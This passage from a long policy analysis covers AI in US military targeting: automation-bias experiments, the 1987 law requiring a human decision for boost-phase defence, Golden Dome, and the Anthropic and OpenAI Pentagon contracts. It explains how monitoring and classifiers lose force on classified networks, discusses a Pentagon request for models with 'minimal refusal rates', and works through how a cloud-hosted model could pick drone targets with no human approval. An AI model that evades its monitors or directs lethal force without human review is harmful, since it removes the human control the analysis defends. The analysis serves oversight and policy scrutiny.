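Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they had ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they received a recommendation from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and in some rounds there was none.

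Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. But changing an answer was sometimes right, so these rates are a better measure of reliance on advice than of excessive trust.

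In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The researchers think that military education helped, but their design could not prove it.

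They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, but this figure may be misleading. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to cover nearly all of them, including those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

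*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting. They built a replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants were given more detail about the evidence. This counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But the experiments measured willingness to strike, and a reviewer who is wary of every recommendation may still miss the one that is wrong.

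Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians under uncertainty in a simulation. When a robot disagreed with them, people reversed their decisions in most cases, even though it disagreed at random. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports Australian shoot-or-don't-shoot experiments in which labels from image-recognition software made no significant difference in simple scenes where people trusted their own eyes.

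People may depend on a machine more when they cannot see the answer for themselves, which could explain these two results. An analyst watching drone video in 2017 could often see the answer, while an officer approving an old database entry in 2026 usually could not unless someone had supplied a recent image.

None of these experiments shows how a trained crew behaves during a war. Survey participants are not tired after a 12-hour shift and have no commander waiting for the next target. The advice in the aircraft test was wrong about half the time, which gave people a reason to stay alert, while a real system might be right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, and Patriot crews had come to trust their system in a similar way before 2003. *Robots in the moral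 loop* ran a longer test, in which 62 cadets worked with a human or robot adviser for three months, but even that was part of a course.

The aircraft test also covered only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice. It missed errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the computer gives no warning. The planners who reportedly expected Maven to flag old data would have made an error of omission. A test of how people respond to advice also cannot show what happened before the advice arrived. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that software may narrow the options before a commander realises that anyone has made a choice. For example, a commander might carefully weigh ten proposed targets and never learn about those the software ranked lower.

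### The revised targeting doctrine

In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI sped up analysis but people still made the final decisions on using force, according to Defence Industry Europe. In Task & Purpose, the retired Air Force general David Deptula made a similar distinction between AI that supports the process of finding and attacking a target and AI that controls that process.

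Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April to give AI a larger role, without announcing the change. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a secondhand account, describes a commander who supervises AI-generated targets, watches for civilians and can veto an attack, perhaps with only seconds to do so. Previously, the commander would have approved each engagement in advance.

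If that description is accurate, the Pentagon relaxed the safeguard by moving people from in the loop to on the loop. Officials could still say that a person makes the final decision, provided they count not vetoing a strike as a decision. The change would matter most when reviewers fall behind, because an overworked officer delays a strike that needs approval but not one that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it.

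The account could have a milder meaning, that people supervise a list of recommendations rather than attacks. If commanders still order each strike, the new doctrine may mostly describe how Central Command already worked. If attacks can begin without such an order, the software and the weapons it directs would together resemble an operator-supervised autonomous weapon and might need senior review under Directive 3000.09. The doctrine's wording would help show which reading is right, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

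## A 1987 law on missile defence and the Golden Dome programme

The Pentagon can revise its targeting doctrine without telling the public whether officers must still order each strike, but in 1987 Congress made a human decision a legal requirement for one kind of weapon. Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (Public Law 100-180) covers defences that attack ballistic missiles early in their flight. Under it, no federal agency may "plan for, fund, or otherwise support the development of" command systems that would let such a defence start directing fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

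An agency could break this law by paying for software, years before anyone put a weapon in orbit. The word "affirmative" seems to rule out a system that fires unless somebody objects, so a human on the loop would not be enough. But the section does not define "decision", which could mean a decision on each shot, on each attack, or only once, to switch the system to automatic in advance.

### The boost phase and Brilliant Pebbles

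A ballistic missile's flight begins with the boost phase, when its rocket motors are burning. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, explains that this is an attractive time to attack the missile because its exhaust is bright and it has not yet released any decoys. In the post-boost phase, a small upper stage called a bus may release several warheads one after another. The warheads then coast through space for tens of minutes. With no air to slow it, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and engineers have not found a reliable way to tell them apart.

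The boost phase lasts only a few minutes, so an interceptor must be nearby when the missile launches. Covering the whole world requires interceptors in low orbits. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983 and nicknamed "Star Wars", explored such weapons. The short time made it tempting to let computers fire them, but a computer that mistook a Soviet space launch for an attack could have started a fight in peacetime.

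That danger is probably why Congress passed section 224, but little is known about how members drafted it. Many of them distrusted the programme. In May 1987, a Senate committee voted 12 to 8 to ban space tests of lasers, particle beams and collision vehicles without congressional approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Votes for 'Star Wars' Curbs*. Congress later placed section 224 among several limits on the programme. Members seem to have wanted tight control, but it is unclear whether they expected a person to approve every shot.

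The programme then adopted Brilliant Pebbles, a design that gave its weapons more independence. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) describes each Pebble as an interceptor inside a small satellite with its own sensors. This removed the need for separate satellites to spot launches and direct the armed satellites. The first phase was to include 4,600 Pebbles.

In June 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney sent Congress the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*. In his covering letter, he called Brilliant Pebbles one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs and credited it with "enhanced availability through autonomy". He did not explain how this autonomy would comply with the 1987 law. (The "Section 224" he cites is a reporting duty in a later act.) The report lists a command centre as a separate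 part of the system. One possible inference is that people there were meant to enable the Pebbles, which would then have chosen their own targets. The government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993, before anyone had to operate it under the law.

### How many seconds a person would get

President Trump revived the idea in January 2025 when he ordered what became Golden Dome, a missile defence programme that was to include interceptors in orbit. *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb, 2026) gives a timetable for shooting down a solid-fuel missile. Frederick Lamb, a physicist and critic of the programme, chaired a 2025 American Physical Society study of missile defence.

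1. The missile's motor ignites, and the clock starts.
2. For the first 45 seconds, the defence probably cannot fire even automatically. One reason is that clouds can hide the missile from satellites.
3. The system usually needs another 30 seconds or more to establish that the rocket is a long-range missile on an attack course.
4. After 150 seconds, a missile from the nearest Russian base is going fast enough to reach Seattle. Its motor could typically burn for about 170 seconds.

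This leaves 75 seconds for a person to decide and for the interceptor to reach the missile. At 4 kilometres a second, an interceptor can cover 300 kilometres in that time. If the person takes 20 seconds to decide, the interceptor can cover only 220 kilometres, so the satellites must be closer together.

Lair and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how many more satellites this would take. If a missile burns for *T* seconds and the interceptor fires *t* seconds after launch, an interceptor with speed *v* can travel a distance of *v*(*T* − *t*). The area it can protect grows with the square of that distance, so for missiles launched from a small area, the number of interceptors needed is roughly proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*)². In Lamb's Seattle example, taking 20 seconds to decide cuts the interceptor's flight time from 75 seconds to 55 and raises the number needed by about 86%.

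The table gives Lair and colleagues' results for interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second, with one interceptor for each missile.

| Time from launch to firing | Four hypothetical fast North Korean missiles (100-second burn) | 110 Chinese missiles in silos (190-second burn) | 34 Russian Sarmat missiles (245-second burn, plus 100 seconds to release warheads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 3,830 | 22,985 | 2,420 |
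| 30 seconds | 5,646 | 27,319 | 2,646 |
| 45 seconds | 9,141 | 33,007 | 2,906 |

Allowing time for a human decision adds fairly little to the cost of defending against slow missiles but a great deal against fast ones. Waiting 45 seconds instead of 30 requires about 10% more interceptors against the Sarmats, 21% more against the Chinese missiles and 62% more against the fast North Korean ones. In the Chinese case, the extra 15 seconds would add about $24 billion to the initial cost, even at a price per interceptor that Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low.

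These times also include detecting and tracking the missile, so even 45 seconds may leave no time for a person to decide. Lair and colleagues write that firing after 15 seconds would leave "functionally no decision time", and they suspect that the Congressional Budget Office assumed a time in that range. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, 2025) cites an estimate that stopping four liquid-fuel missiles from North Korea would take at least 1,600 interceptors, assuming the system fires automatically without verifying the threat. Some of the smaller constellations publicly discussed may therefore depend on a way of operating that section 224 forbids agencies to develop.

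The time available also looked longer when Congress passed the law. In 1990, two supporters of Brilliant Pebbles assumed that a Soviet SS-18 needed about 600 seconds from launch to the release of its last warhead. Lair and colleagues calculate that its motors burned for only 245 to 264 seconds. Modern solid-fuel missiles burn for about three minutes, and Wright cites Pentagon studies showing that engineers could build missiles that burn for less than a minute. A defence that cannot fire until 45 seconds after launch would have under 15 seconds left for its interceptor to reach such a missile, and removing the person from the decision would not solve that problem.

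### Control that changes with the threat

On 14 September 2026, General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said that in peacetime the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop". As the threat accelerates, he said, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation" (quoted in Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*).

Gopalaswamy and Dant support the programme and accept that people could not approve each shot in a large attack, because hundreds of missiles might take off together and the system would have to assign an interceptor to each within seconds. But they compare Guetlein's scheme to a slider and ask who moves it, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes it move. They want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them, as Israel's Home Front Command does for public warnings. Its alerts can go out within seconds of a radar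 detection, without a person's approval.

The Israeli example supports rehearsing the rules, but it is a weaker argument for automatic fire, because a false alert sends people to shelters for a while, whereas a mistaken interception could destroy another country's space rocket. Lair and colleagues warn that a system built to fire very quickly might attack peaceful launches. Even a correct interception can harm people, because the warhead may survive and explode short of its target, possibly in an allied country. An officer with ten seconds to decide could hardly weigh that risk, so planners would have to consider it beforehand.

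Guetlein's scheme also fits poorly with one of the programme's priorities. According to Arms Control Today's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he said on 17 September that Golden Dome would concentrate on attacks by rogue states and on "decapitation" strikes, or surprise attacks on a country's leaders. A surprise attack would probably come while the system was on its peacetime setting, and the leaders with authority to approve a shot might be the targets. The Pentagon could give that authority to officers on watch, which would keep a person in the loop, or leave more automation switched on in peacetime. The programme's first stage, due by 2028, relies on existing defences, so the conflict would grow if space-based interceptors followed.

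Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, expect a boost-phase defence to make crises "faster, more automated, more mistake-prone". They also doubt that it would work, and in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) they see no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. If they are right, the United States could take on the risk of automatic fire without gaining much protection.

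### What counts as an affirmative human decision

**One decision per shot** would give people the most control, and it matches Guetlein's description of peacetime. It might be possible against a single missile launched by accident. But the law does not clearly require it. Congress could have required approval for every interceptor, but instead it regulated the moment when a defence begins to "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire".

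**One decision per attack** fits those words better. An officer would see the launches, conclude that an attack had begun and order the defence to respond. Computers would then match interceptors to missiles. This reading also explains the phrase "an appropriate level of authority", since a senior officer could make one such decision in time but not hundreds. The delay would matter most for the first missiles, because the defence could fire at any launched after the order without waiting for another decision.

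**With one order in advance**, a person could switch on automatic mode before any missile had taken off, as crews already do with some air defences. Defenders of this approach could argue that switching it on is an affirmative human decision, and that the system can do nothing on its own until somebody makes it. This argument is reasonable if the order comes minutes before an expected attack. But if an officer gives the order on Monday and a rocket takes off on Thursday, the computer decides that an attack has begun. The law would then do little to prevent the mistake it was presumably written to stop.

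Past practice does not settle the matter. A study by the National Academies found that the commander of a surface-based boost-phase defence would need authority from the national leadership to launch as soon as a missile was detected. The leaders would decide in advance, but a commander would still order the launch, so this supports delegating the decision to a lower rank more than handing it to a computer. The autonomy of Brilliant Pebbles suggests that officials thought the law allowed weapons some independence after a human order, but it does not show how long such an order could remain in force.

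The text therefore best supports the reading that the law requires one decision per attack. An advance order could come close to this if it covered only one launch area and expired after a few minutes. If the Pentagon treated a standing order as sufficient, it would have *reinterpreted* the safeguard.

### Whether the law applies to Golden Dome

The official compilation of February 2025 still lists section 224. The section's heading refers to the Strategic Defense Initiative, but its text covers any federal agency and any "strategic defense", so the rule did not end with that programme. When Congress repealed the nearby section 222 in 2011, it left section 224 in place. The compilation predates the defence act for 2026, so it does not include any changes that act may have made to the section. No final act for 2027 was known to be public in early December.

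Officials and lawyers do not seem to have publicly discussed how section 224 applies to Golden Dome, although they may have done so in classified or contract documents. The question already matters because the government is paying companies to develop the system. In August 2026, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed the first of four milestones for space-based interceptors. Arms Control Today cites a Bloomberg report that this milestone included moving data from sensors to interceptors, and that flight tests would begin in 2027.

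The Pentagon will not decide on production until companies have shown that the interceptors are feasible, according to Breaking Defense's *Space-based interceptor contractors passed first Golden Dome milestone* (2026). Guetlein has also said that the Pentagon will not produce them for boost-phase defence unless they are "affordable and scalable", as quoted in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors*. But section 224 restricts development, so the legal question arises before any decision on production.

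Section 224 prevents agencies from developing the command system for any defence that cannot work unless a computer starts the shooting, and Congress may have intended this. Supporters of Golden Dome could reasonably object that a 1987 rule should not bind a modern defence. They could ask Congress to amend it, which would *relax* the safeguard openly.

The law also has a gap, because section 224 covers only the boost and post-boost phases. According to Defense Daily, the planned interceptors would attack missiles in midcourse as well. The law would require a human decision to fire at a missile whose motor was still burning, when there is hardly time for one. It would not require a human decision for the same interceptor to fire at the missile's warhead ten minutes later, when an officer might have time to consider the shot.

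## Military contracts for commercial AI models

Congress wrote the 1987 rule on missile defence into law, so it stays in force until Congress changes it. Most limits on the military use of commercial language models have come from the companies that make the models, through contracts and technical controls. A contract binds the Pentagon only as long as it keeps that supplier, and the controls depend on who runs the model and whose computers it runs on.

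### Who runs the model

A company that offers a chatbot to the public can train the model to refuse certain requests and monitor how people use it. It can also run separate programs, known as filters or classifiers, that check requests and answers and can block them. These protections make up the company's safety stack. Customers must also accept a usage policy that rules out some purposes.

Trained refusals stay with the model wherever it runs, but a company can lose its filters and monitoring on a classified military network. Filters work only while whoever runs the model keeps them switched on, and the company can't monitor use if it can't see the records.

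Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Gov, a version of its Claude model that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement, based on largely undisputed evidence. A program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how Claude Gov behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a part in the Minab school strike, he said he did not know.

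Trained refusals can also be too strict for a new user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Its refusals were designed for anonymous members of the public and had not been changed for a government agency with expertise and a legitimate purpose. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. Military customers therefore have a sound reason to want different refusals, though not necessarily fewer safeguards.

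### Anthropic's two limits

By January 2026, Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for military work. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted those bans for some time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

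The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing all lawful uses in every contract for AI services. According to the Arms Control Association, the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

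Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. Better models could eventually remove the first objection, but they would probably strengthen the second because they could infer more from the same data.

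The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that officials also said they could not negotiate individual uses with Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit.

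If Michael's account is right, that procedure would have been a poor safeguard. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have about three seconds to decide, which is too little time to phone the software's supplier. But the Pentagon could have avoided the problem by using other software for such work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The designation would imply that the company endangered national security, while using the Act would imply that it was essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

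The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest contract draft, "I think we are very close here".

In a memo supporting the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in court showed that the company lacked the access to do this. Without that access, Anthropic also couldn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude in an autonomous weapon, and might never find out that it had. The limits could still have mattered, because they gave Pentagon lawyers a rule to apply and Anthropic a reason to refuse to supply the next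 model. But they relied on the Pentagon's good faith, and by March neither side trusted the other.

### Two rulings and a replacement

The government used two procurement laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged these actions in separate courts. The California case concerned a law that covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other models, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. On 27 August, the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them.

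On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the other law, which dates from 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also considered balancing risks from new technology to be part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

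On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The case concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier, so even a victory for Anthropic would not settle whether a language model is fit to direct weapons.

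In February, Claude was the only such model available on classified military systems. On 10 September, Michael said that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other models, and that the Maven targeting work had moved months earlier, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

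Anthropic never withdrew its limits, but the Pentagon bypassed them by using models they did not cover. The limits had been effective only as long as the Pentagon had no good substitute for Claude, an unwritten condition that lasted just a few months after the dispute became public.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the day Hegseth's deadline expired, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement for classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. OpenAI describes four protections:

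1. The models run only in the cloud, meaning in remote data centres that users reach through a network. OpenAI does not supply them for edge deployment, in which a model runs on a device in the field.
2. OpenAI controls the safety stack and can update its classifiers.
3. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".
4. The contract limits the uses of the models.

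OpenAI argued that other companies had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a fair criticism of Claude Gov. In an internal memo that became public, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". If the layer works as OpenAI describes, OpenAI has rebuilt some of the control that Anthropic lost on classified networks, because it can run and change checks there.

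A classifier can check only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose someone sends the model a drone picture and asks it to rank 12 vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers. An officer may study the ranking before deciding what to do, or a program may send the first vehicle's coordinates straight to an armed drone. The request and the answer can be identical in both cases. OpenAI can't tell them apart unless it knows what the military has connected to the model.

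The cleared staff might find that out. OpenAI describes their role "in the loop" as helping the government and improving its systems over time. They do not approve each use, as a weapon's operator in the loop would. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that a contract amendment of 27 February lets the company's engineers work at combatant commands. They would be well placed there to notice misuse, but their main job would be to make the military's projects work. A section of the amendment headed "System Oversight" might explain what they can inspect or stop, but the government redacted all of it.

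The published contract terms are also narrower than the red lines. OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether. Under the contract, its system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulations or department policy require human control. If none of these requires human control in a particular case, the clause doesn't forbid the use. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a Pentagon lawyer could argue is different from human control. The next sentence of the contract requires testing for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which suggests that the drafters expected some such use.

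OpenAI did get stronger wording on surveillance. Anthropic had wanted its contract to forbid the bulk collection of Americans' public information, including location and browsing data bought from brokers. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). OpenAI's original wording barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. After public criticism, the company announced on 2 March that it had added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would also need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

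Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet formally signed it. The addition comes close to what Anthropic had asked for, but it covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, so it may not cover a search aimed at foreigners that also collects a great deal about Americans. The announced changes did not alter the weapons clause.

### Can a model in a data centre direct a weapon?

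OpenAI says its cloud-only arrangement would not permit its models to power fully autonomous weapons, because this "would require edge deployment". That is not true of autonomous weapons in general, because the Pentagon defines them by whether an operator has to choose the targets, not by where the computer is.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres a second towards vehicles a kilometre away. It sends a 200-kilobyte picture to a data centre over a link that carries one megabit a second, which takes 1.6 seconds. The signals might spend another half-second travelling to the data centre and back through a high-orbit satellite, and the model there might take five seconds to pick a vehicle. The drone receives the answer after about seven seconds, when it has flown 140 metres and has more than 40 seconds left before impact.

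Lock-on software aboard the drone, of a kind common in Ukraine, could steer it the rest of the way. OpenAI's model would have stayed in the cloud, and no person would have approved the target.

A seven-second delay rules out some uses, such as a defence that has only three seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. Bandwidth limits the number of drones, since 100 of them sending such a picture every ten seconds would need 16 megabits a second. Jamming would cut a drone off from the model just as it would from a human pilot. But if the model picks targets before launch, the drone or missile can carry the coordinates, and jamming the link to the data centre after launch would be too late.

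Cloud-only deployment therefore prevents OpenAI's model from controlling a drone that, like the Russian V2U, can search without radio contact. It also leaves a connection that OpenAI or the military could cut if something went wrong. These limits are useful, but they do not require a person to review the model's answer before an attack.

Anthropic had rejected a similar compromise, under which its models would have analysed intelligence in the cloud without making decisions to kill. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a report in The Atlantic, writes that Anthropic considered the boundary between cloud and edge in modern military networks "less a wall and more of a gradient". The Decoder makes the same objection with the example of a drone that gets its targeting decisions from a server.

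Anthropic was open to some work on such systems. In 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms, and Anthropic reportedly submitted a pitch, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A model that turns a commander's spoken order into instructions for a swarm could run in a data centre whether the commander chose every target or only the area to search, so knowing where the model ran would reveal little about how much the commander decided.

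OpenAI's better reply is that the cloud is only one of several protections. Its statement also cites the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its own staff as reasons why its models cannot power autonomous weapons. Imperfect protections can be strong together if they fail for different reasons, but several of these could fail for the same reason, because the classifiers, the engineers and the company's lawyers all depend on information about what happens after the model answers. Regular access to the connected software, and to records of who approved each strike, would do more for human control than keeping the model off the drone.

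### Policies as they stood at signing

Some critics worried in March that the Pentagon could weaken the weapons clause by changing its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the standards for its systems. This promise became more important in June, when Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09.

The published wording supports OpenAI only in part. The sentence on testing cites the directive dated 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so it could mean whatever policy is in force. Another clause may resolve this, but The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, which left outsiders unable to check its claims.

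If OpenAI is right that its contract preserves the 2023 directive, the Pentagon would still have to allow appropriate human judgement when using OpenAI's models, even if a new directive dropped that duty and it no longer applied to the use of other suppliers' models. That would be a real protection, but the contract would presumably preserve the 2023 directive's exemptions and waiver too, and that directive never required approval of each attack.

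A fixed standard can also become outdated. If officials tighten the directive after an accident, the contract would not automatically include the stricter rules, although the military would still have to follow them.

OpenAI is the obvious party to enforce the promise, and its statement names one remedy, ending the contract. To use it, the company would have to discover a violation and be willing to give up the work. It has seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Pentagon now has other suppliers. A civilian harmed by a violation is not a party to the contract and would probably have no claim under it. Congress could demand the contract's text and ask how the Pentagon follows it, but members would need to know enough about the classified uses to ask the right questions.

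### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, which included part of a contract document the outlet had obtained through a lawsuit. OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, "Mission Models", which the document defined as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates". The document did not describe the requests these models should accept.

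OpenAI said the document was a draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the final contract did not contain it. The evidence is confusing. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to some version of the amendment. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer eventually said the document was not the final version and promised to supply the correct one.

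A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. OpenAI made the broader claim that it never agreed to such language, but the spokesman's statement does not rule out that an earlier contract contained it. The 27 February amendment keeps the heading on Mission Models, but the government redacted the text beneath it. The papers therefore show that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, which OpenAI's own account supports, but not that OpenAI agreed.

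Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant little or no protection on the model. It could also have a milder meaning. If officials send a model 10,000 requests, and it refuses the 10 it should and another 490 by mistake, its refusal rate is 5%. Retraining could remove the mistakes and bring the rate down to 0.1% without making the model any less safe. But a contract that asks for the lowest possible rate would favour a model that refuses nothing. A better contract would require separate counts of wrongful refusals and of requests that the model should have refused but accepted.

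### What other companies accepted and what the military uses

In 2025, Google and xAI, the maker of Grok, signed prototype agreements like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. All four companies agreed to share expertise with the Pentagon, take part in simulated exercises and forecast risks from future models. Under the contracts, the companies would refine their models in areas that included autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' later talk of firm red lines. The doubt is reasonable, but "autonomous systems" can include an unarmed supply vehicle, so agreeing to work on them does not by itself break a ban on autonomous weapons.

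Google and xAI also later reached agreements for classified networks. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. None of the released Google or xAI papers contains an oversight section like OpenAI's, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' classified-network agreements, which may contain one.

| | What one side requested | What the parties agreed | What the military uses |
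|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The Pentagon wanted all lawful uses, without company limits | OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes, with clauses on weapons and surveillance. The full Google and xAI terms are not public | ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude in Maven |
| Refusals | The Pentagon proposed "minimal refusal rates" | OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the final contract includes this | Government-tuned models, with no public figures on refusals |
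| Location | OpenAI wanted its models kept in the cloud | OpenAI says the contract is cloud-only | ChatGPT runs on both classified and unclassified networks |

*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon approved a military version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing. Grok became available on GenAI.mil at about the same time. Such testing may show that a system protects military data without showing how the model responds to a request for help with an unlawful strike.

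One official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil did not let users connect the models to other programs or build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. If so, a person had to read each answer and decide what to do with it, which kept people in control even if nobody had designed it for that purpose. The official described the restriction as a drawback, saying that someone with a private Claude subscription could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems, and that the department had "a vision to get there".

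## Testing and reviewing a system again after it changes

If the Pentagon lets GenAI.mil users build agents, its earlier tests of the platform's models will no longer match the setup in use. A test covers a model together with whatever the testers connected to it, and new connections can change the result even when the model stays the same.

### One agent or a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of Anthropic's Claude to compare single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model and doing the same jobs. For the programming jobs, each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager split the work into eight parts and assigned them to the programmers, who could not message one another.

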